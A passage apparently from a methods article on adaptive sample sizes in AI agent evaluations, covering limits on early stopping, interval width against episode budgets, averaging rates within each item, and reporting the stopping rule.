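Those savings are unlikely to carry over to small agent tests. The validation used question-answering and writing benchmarks with many more runs than needed, and Pilditch expects less scope for stopping early when a test has fewer items or repeats. None of the nine settings had a rate below 1%, so the validation didn't cover the safeguard for rare events, which he tested separately. A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one of his simulations, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value only about 80%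 of the time.

The target interval width also has to suit the budget. For a single scenario with a true rate of 50%, an interval 5 points wide takes about 1,900 independent episodes. An interval 20 points wide takes about 120, which is more realistic for agent evaluations but still far more than most cells have.

Adaptive testing makes full reporting more important, because by design it gives scenarios different numbers of episodes. If a scenario with no events stops after 30 episodes and one with a 50% event rate runs for 120, adding up the counts gives 60 events in 150 episodes, or 40%, while the average of the two rates is 25%. Pilditch avoids this distortion by averaging within each item first.

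Evaluators should publish the stopping rule as well, since the same count can support different estimates under different rules. Suppose they observe two events in three episodes. If they had planned to run three episodes, the usual unbiased estimate of the event rate is two thirds. If they had planned to stop at the second event, the unbiased estimate is one half.
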